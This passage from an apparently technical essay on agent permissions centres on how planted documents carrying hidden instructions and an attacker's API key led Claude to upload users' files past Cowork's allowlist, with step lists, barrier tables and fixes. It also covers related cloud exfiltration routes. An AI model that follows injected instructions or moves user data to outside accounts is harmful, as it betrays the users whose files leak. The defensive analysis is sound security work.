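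The rule doesn't cover an agent that starts by itself when a server fails at night, because no user is present. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes a system that combines the two models. Each agent has its own identity, which the customer can restrict to read-only access. When a read-only agent needs to make a change, it requests temporary additional rights on behalf of a user.

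Official guidance favours giving agents their own identities. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say each agent should have unique keys or certificates and be listed in a register, and that systems should refuse any unlisted agent. NIST also wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, but tied to the person or system operating them. It thinks companies can build much of this with existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access without handing over a password.

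The details remain unsettled. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) set out NIST's questions for a planned project. They asked how an agent should prove that it may take a particular action, how a user should delegate authority to it, and how to set minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the responses and is still open for comments. It uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the February paper used "AI".

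Booth and colleagues limited the first stage to agents that companies run on systems they control. Consumers' agents are harder to deal with because if someone gives a shopping agent their password, the shop may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. NIST says work on separate credentials for such agents, tied to the user's identity, is still at an early stage. It expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also easy.

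## How data leaves through an approved destination

A broker can keep the user's keys out of an agent's reach, but an attacker can place a valid key to their own account where the agent will read and use it. This is an attacker-supplied credential, and the attacker may only need to open an account with the service to get one. In Claude Cowork, researchers used such a key to move a user's files out of the virtual machine to an address the allowlist permitted, even though the virtual machine was intact and the egress proxy was working.

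### Rehberger's report in October 2025

The weakness first appeared in claude.ai. In 2025 Anthropic began letting the code that Claude runs there make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", limited the code to a short list of sites, mostly suppliers of software packages. Johann Rehberger, whose attack on Codex used an allowed Microsoft domain, focused on the first entry in the list, `api.anthropic.com`. Every developer who builds on Claude can use that address with their own account.

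*Claude Pirate*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how a hijacked Claude could send a user's data to his Anthropic account. He first considered having Claude send text as a chat message. He then found that Anthropic's Files API, which stores files for later use with Claude, would accept whole files of up to 30 MB each. In his demonstration, a user asked Claude to analyse a document Rehberger had prepared. Claude followed the instructions in the document, saved the user's latest conversation to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account with his API key.

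Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. He wrote in his post that the default network setting was itself a security vulnerability. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such reports are in scope and said a fault in its process had led to the closure.

How a company labels the problem affects which fix it looks for. A company that blames the model for obeying a malicious document trains the model to resist, while one that blames the network setting can narrow it. For the second fix, Rehberger suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork follows the same principle.

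### The January 2026 disclosure

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the route Rehberger had reported also worked in Cowork. Willison (2026) called the route a "creative workaround" for Cowork's allowlist in a post also titled *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published on 14 January, 81 days after Rehberger's report.

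In PromptArmor's demonstration, the user attached a folder of confidential property papers, including appraisals and loan estimates. The user also added a document from elsewhere that was supposed to help Claude analyse them. It contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key. The user then asked for the analysis:

1. Claude read the added document, so its instructions joined the user's request in the prompt.
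2. Claude followed them and selected one of the user's files, a loan estimate.
3. Code in the virtual machine sent the file to the Files API, with the attacker's key in the request.
4. The egress proxy found `api.anthropic.com` on the allowlist and forwarded the request.
5. Anthropic's service accepted the key and stored the file in the attacker's account.
6. The attacker could then open the file there and ask Claude questions about it.

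The stolen file contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

This demonstration used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. PromptArmor also got Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injection better, to upload customer records. In that test, a user building a software tool had added a malicious integration guide. These tests show that the attack can work but don't measure how often it succeeds.

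PromptArmor said it published because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and left users to guard against it. Two days later, Apostol (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* that Anthropic planned to update Cowork's virtual machine and the way it interacted with the API.

### What each barrier checked

The request had to get past five barriers:

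| Barrier | What it checked | Why the request passed |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to attach the folder, add the document and start the task | Each step looked ordinary, and Cowork didn't ask before the upload |
| Model | Whether to follow the text it had read | It treated the document's instructions as part of the task |
| Virtual machine | Which of the computer's files the code could open | The user had attached the folder |
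| Egress proxy | The destination's name | The name was on the allowlist |
| Anthropic's service | Whether the key was valid | The key belonged to a real account |

Anthropic relied partly on users to guard against prompt injection. Its support page warned them about granting access to sensitive files and told them to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate an attack, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, and quoted Willison's view that it is unfair to ask non-programmers to spot such actions.

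I think the advice wouldn't have helped most programmers either. A user could see the request only by expanding a panel that showed the running command, and the upload might have finished by then. Anyone who looked would have seen a request to Anthropic, which Cowork contacts throughout every task. The only thing wrong with the request was that its key, a long string of characters, belonged to somebody else.

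The model had a better chance of catching the Cowork attack than the phishing exercise, where a user entered the instructions. In the Cowork case, the user had asked for an analysis and never for an upload, and the key came from a document. Anthropic says there was nothing anomalous for the model layer to catch in either case, but that is fair only for the phishing exercise. Rehberger's attack worked on his first try, but Claude then refused it for some time, seemingly in part because a readable key was present. He eventually found a version that worked reliably enough to record, so a model can't be relied on to catch this attack.

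The virtual machine confined the code to the files the user had attached, as Anthropic intended, and the proxy applied its allowlist correctly. But no barrier checked whether the account in the request belonged to the person using Cowork.

### What the allowlist permitted

The entry for Anthropic's API amounted to this rule:

allow(host)

Cowork needed something much narrower, which was permission to perform certain operations for one customer:

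allow(host, account, operation)

Anthropic treated the first rule as if it had the effect of the second. But a rule that checks only the host either allows every account and operation on that host or blocks them all.

Suppose a service has one million accounts and offers 20 operations, and an agent needs five of those operations on its user's account. The host rule permits all 20 million combinations of account and operation. If the operator only blocks file uploads, 19 million combinations remain, and some of the other operations may also carry data. If the operator only limits the agent to the user's account, 20 remain, and none of them directly involves a stranger's account. This difference shows why blocking the Files API alone would have been a poor fix, although the number of combinations doesn't measure risk, since an attacker needs only one that works.

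Anthropic says it used to think of the allowlist as a destination filter, but now thinks "capability grant" may be a better description. On this view, adding a domain gives the agent every function that anyone can reach through it. An operator deciding whether to allow a site should therefore ask what someone with their own account could do there, as well as whether the company that runs it is trustworthy. Asking only about the company would not have ruled out Anthropic's API, which was about as trustworthy a destination as Cowork could have had.

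#### The key decides who receives the file

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an uploaded file belongs to a workspace, a division of a customer's account, and any API key with access to that workspace can read the file. The sender doesn't have to name a recipient, because the key used for the upload determines which workspace the file goes to.

Millions of people can share an address such as `api.anthropic.com`, so the host name doesn't identify the customer. If a firm could reach the service only at `acme.example.com`, and that address accepted only the firm's keys, a rule allowing the address would also identify the account.

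#### How this differs from a stolen key

Unlike the phishing exercise, the Cowork attack exposed none of the user's credentials, and the defences that work against theft mostly don't work against it:

| | The attacker steals the user's key | The attacker supplies a key |
|---|---|---|
| What leaves the machine | The key, and later whatever it opens | The user's files |
| Does the attacker need an unlisted server? | Usually | No |
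| Does it help to keep the user's key outside the sandbox? | Yes | No |
| Does it help to revoke the user's key? | Yes, it ends the access | No |
| Whose account records the activity? | The user's | The attacker's |

The theft is hard to discover because the service records the upload under the attacker's account. A victim who checked their own account's API activity would presumably not find it. Anthropic could close the attacker's account once someone identified it, but the attacker might already have downloaded the files.

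A credential broker can help if it replaces any credential already in the request with the user's key. The attacker's key then never reaches the service, and the file ends up in the user's account. If the broker adds the user's key only when the request has none, it leaves the attacker's key in place.

### The proxy inside the virtual machine

Anthropic's May 2026 report describes the fix, a second proxy inside the virtual machine that intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API. The proxy passes a request only if its credential is the session token issued to that virtual machine. It rejects requests that carry an attacker's key before they leave the machine.

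The proxy also blocks headers that would make the service fetch a web address. The service's own computers would make that request, so it would never pass through the customer's egress proxy. Without this block, a hijacked agent with a valid session token might put a secret in the address and have Anthropic's servers contact the attacker's site. Checking the token wouldn't prevent this, because the token would be the right one.

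#### Why the server couldn't tell the requests apart

Anthropic runs both Cowork and the API, but it says a request from Cowork looks the same on its servers as one from any other API client. That makes the upload hard to refuse at the server. In this case the servers received a valid key and a file, as they would if a customer were storing their own document.

The sender's network address wouldn't have shown whether a request came from Cowork either. A developer might use Cowork in one window and run a program with a separate, legitimate API key in another, and both would send requests from the same computer. Something on that computer has to distinguish traffic that started inside the virtual machine from traffic that didn't, and a proxy inside the virtual machine can do this.

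#### Testing the fix

Assume that Cowork needs only to send prompts to the model. The table compares the original rule, the fix and a complete rule that tests the host, account and operation:

| Host | Credential | Operation | Original rule | With the fix | Complete rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Session token | Send a prompt | Forwarded | Forwarded | Forwarded |
| Anthropic's API | Session token | Upload a file | Forwarded | Forwarded | Refused |
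| Anthropic's API | Session token | Trigger a server-side fetch | Forwarded | Refused | Refused |
| Anthropic's API | Attacker's key | Send a prompt | Forwarded | Refused | Refused |
| Anthropic's API | Attacker's key | Upload a file | Forwarded | Refused | Refused |
| An unlisted site | Either | Any | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The fifth row is the attack PromptArmor demonstrated, and the fourth is close to Rehberger's first idea. The fix stops both because it checks the credential for every operation.

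In the second row, the fix forwards a request that the complete rule refuses. Cowork's session token has reduced rights, so Anthropic's service might still refuse the upload. If the service accepted it, the file would go to the user's account, where the attacker couldn't read it without further access.

The fix depends on the virtual machine not being compromised. A malicious program with full control of the virtual machine could presumably disable the new proxy running there, and the outer egress proxy would still permit `api.anthropic.com`. Accomplish AI's escape from Cowork in July started from that level of control. The new proxy is also custom software, which Anthropic says to be wary of. I still think the proxy belongs inside the virtual machine, because the original attack needed only an ordinary command, and an attacker now also has to take over the virtual machine.

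### Telling a service which accounts to accept

A company can also have the service refuse requests from accounts the company hasn't approved. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes such a control. The company's proxy decrypts each request to Claude and adds a header that lists the approved organisations. Anthropic refuses the request if its credential belongs to an organisation that isn't on the list. The check covers API keys as well as ordinary logins, so an attacker's key should fail even though it's valid.

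The header supplies the information missing in the Cowork case. Anthropic can match a key to its owner, so the proxy doesn't have to recognise every good or bad key.

The company has to control the header, though, because a hijacked program could add its own header naming the attacker's organisation. Anthropic therefore instructs its government customers to have the proxy remove any such header sent by the client and set a new one. All traffic, including traffic from virtual machines, must also go through the proxy, because Anthropic doesn't restrict requests that arrive without the header.

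Anthropic offers Tenant Restrictions to organisations on its Enterprise plan and to those that use its developer console. Cowork's first users were individual subscribers on the Max plan, few of whom would run a decrypting proxy at home, so they needed a fix inside the product.

GitHub accepts a similar header, in which a company can list up to 20 enterprises. GitHub then accepts web, API and Git requests only from members of those enterprises (GitHub, *Enterprise access restrictions now supports multiple enterprises*, 2025). This works only for enterprises that use managed accounts, which the company controls. The firm that owns `acme/shop` couldn't use it if its developers worked through personal GitHub accounts.

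GitHub's *EMU enterprise access restrictions via corporate proxies (public preview)* (2025) recommends that some customers instead use their own subdomain of `GHE.com`. Traffic to the company's projects then has a distinct address, and the proxy doesn't need to add a header. An allowlist that includes that subdomain but not `github.com` would keep the agent away from strangers' projects. It would also block the public code on `github.com`, so many firms would have to allow `github.com` again, preferably for downloads only.

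The method works only with services that support it. Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows which services Microsoft listed in September 2026. ChatGPT, Claude, GitHub, Google Workspace, Slack and Dropbox accept a header that restricts accounts or domains. The list doesn't include a package registry, but it may be incomplete, because Microsoft says its tool works with any service that supports this kind of restriction.

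### Storage needs two checks

Cloud storage companies were dealing with this problem before AI agents came along. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, warns that developers can bring personal credentials onto a company network and use them to move company data into their own storage. Tracebit, a security company, explains that blocking Amazon's storage isn't a solution because the company's own programs need to reach it. Once the network allows that access, an attacker can bring credentials for a different account.

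AWS's *Establish permissions guardrails using data perimeters* describes controls meant to ensure that only trusted identities access trusted resources from expected networks. A company can apply two of them at a VPC endpoint, a private connection between its virtual network and an AWS service. One checks which organisation the credential belongs to, and the other checks which organisation owns the storage folder, or bucket.

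Both are necessary because a storage request names a bucket as well as carrying a credential. AWS describes a developer who sets up a bucket in a personal account and configures it to accept the developer's work credentials. The developer can then send company data to that bucket with a key that the company issued. A hijacked agent could do the same with an attacker's bucket. There are four combinations:

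| Credential | Bucket | What could happen | Which check stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | The company's | Normal work | Neither |
| The company's | An outsider's | Company data goes to the outsider | Bucket |
| An outsider's | An outsider's | Company data goes to the outsider | Credential or bucket |
| An outsider's | The company's | An outsider reads or changes company data, if the bucket permits it | Credential |

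The third row is closest to the Cowork attack. With the Files API, the key determines the recipient, so checking the key covers both the sender and the destination. A storage fix that, like Cowork's, checked only the credential would miss the attack in the second row. A credential broker could even make that attack easier by attaching the company's real key to a request for the attacker's bucket.

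These controls also need exceptions. A business partner may send a presigned URL, a link that already contains the partner's authorisation to upload or download a file. AWS treats the request as the partner's, so the credential check would refuse it. The check would also refuse computers that download Amazon's Linux packages without a credential. AWS's examples keep such exceptions narrow by naming the partner's account, the bucket and the permitted action. Requests from a company's offices have to travel over a private connection to AWS, or the endpoint policy won't apply to them.

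Even refused requests can leak data. Tracebit found that when an endpoint refused certain requests to an outsider's database, a record of each refusal could still appear in the outsider's activity log. An attacker who had already compromised credentials in the victim's account could hide up to about 1 KB of data in each record. Sending 30 MB this way, the size of one large upload to the Files API, would have taken roughly 30,000 refused requests. AWS changed its logging in September 2024 to prevent this.

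### Keys that skip the sign-in check

Microsoft's tenant restrictions address a problem similar to that of an attacker-supplied key. A tenant is one customer's separate area of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Understand and test Universal Tenant Restrictions* explains that an employee could create a tenant with a trial licence, sign in to it from work and copy company files there. Blocking outside file-sharing sites wouldn't stop this, because the files would be going to Microsoft.

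The basic restriction checks the account when someone signs in. Microsoft describes two ways round it:

- In token infiltration, the person signs in on a personal device, copies the resulting access token to a work computer and uses it there. No sign-in takes place on the company's network.
- In anonymous sharing, the person creates a folder that anyone with the link can use. Nobody has to sign in.

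An API key planted in a document works much like an infiltrated token, because the attacker obtained it elsewhere and the agent only has to use it. A company that restricted sign-ins to Claude but didn't check API keys would still have been vulnerable to the Cowork attack.

Microsoft's stronger version also checks requests made after sign-in, a feature it calls data-plane protection. According to Microsoft's documentation, this feature currently covers only Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach mail, files and other data in Microsoft 365. For other companies' applications that use Microsoft's login, the restriction applies only at sign-in. If such an application issues its own API keys, requests made with a planted key could avoid the check altogether.

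### Package registries and an agent's actual needs

Rehberger warned that other sites on Claude's default allowlist might allow similar attacks. Package registries are obvious candidates, since an agent could use an attacker's login to publish the `acme/shop` code to npm.

An account rule is hard to apply here because the useful packages belong to thousands of publishers, so the firm can't limit the agent to one owner. But the agent doesn't need an account to download a public package, so a decrypting proxy that permits only downloads could also refuse any request to the registry that carries a credential. This would block an attacker's login without the proxy having to recognise it.

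If the firm treats its allowlist as a grant of capabilities, it can write down what the agent needs from each service before choosing a rule:

| Service | Account the agent needs | Operation it needs | A rule that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | The firm's | Send prompts | Pass only the session's own token |
| GitHub | The firm's | Download `acme/shop` | Pass only downloads of that project |
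| npm | None | Download public packages | Pass only downloads that carry no credential |

Every row requires a proxy that can read the request.

### Leaks that an account check can't stop

An account check doesn't control who can read data inside the permitted account. If an agent uploaded a salary spreadsheet to a shared workspace through the Files API, any key with access to that workspace could be used to read it. Anthropic's documentation warns that all service accounts and all users whose role allows API access can use an organisation's default workspace. It advises customers to use a dedicated workspace for files that must stay separate.

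The permitted account may also be partly public. Suppose `acme` publishes its documentation in an open GitHub project. A hijacked agent with write access to that project could use the firm's own account to copy private code there, where anyone could read it. In the earlier auditor example, too, an approved recipient should not have received the raw invoice rows. AWS calls its perimeter controls coarse-grained for this reason, and tells customers to keep refining individual permissions as well.

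With some allowed services, the operator has no account to check. A site may accept anonymous uploads, or a link, such as a presigned URL, may grant permission to write. A program may also reject the proxy's certificate, which prevents the proxy from reading the credential. In these cases, the operator can restrict the operations if the proxy can read them, or remove the site from the allowlist. If the agent's work requires uploads to such a site, the operator has to limit which files the agent can open, because any file it can read could be uploaded there.
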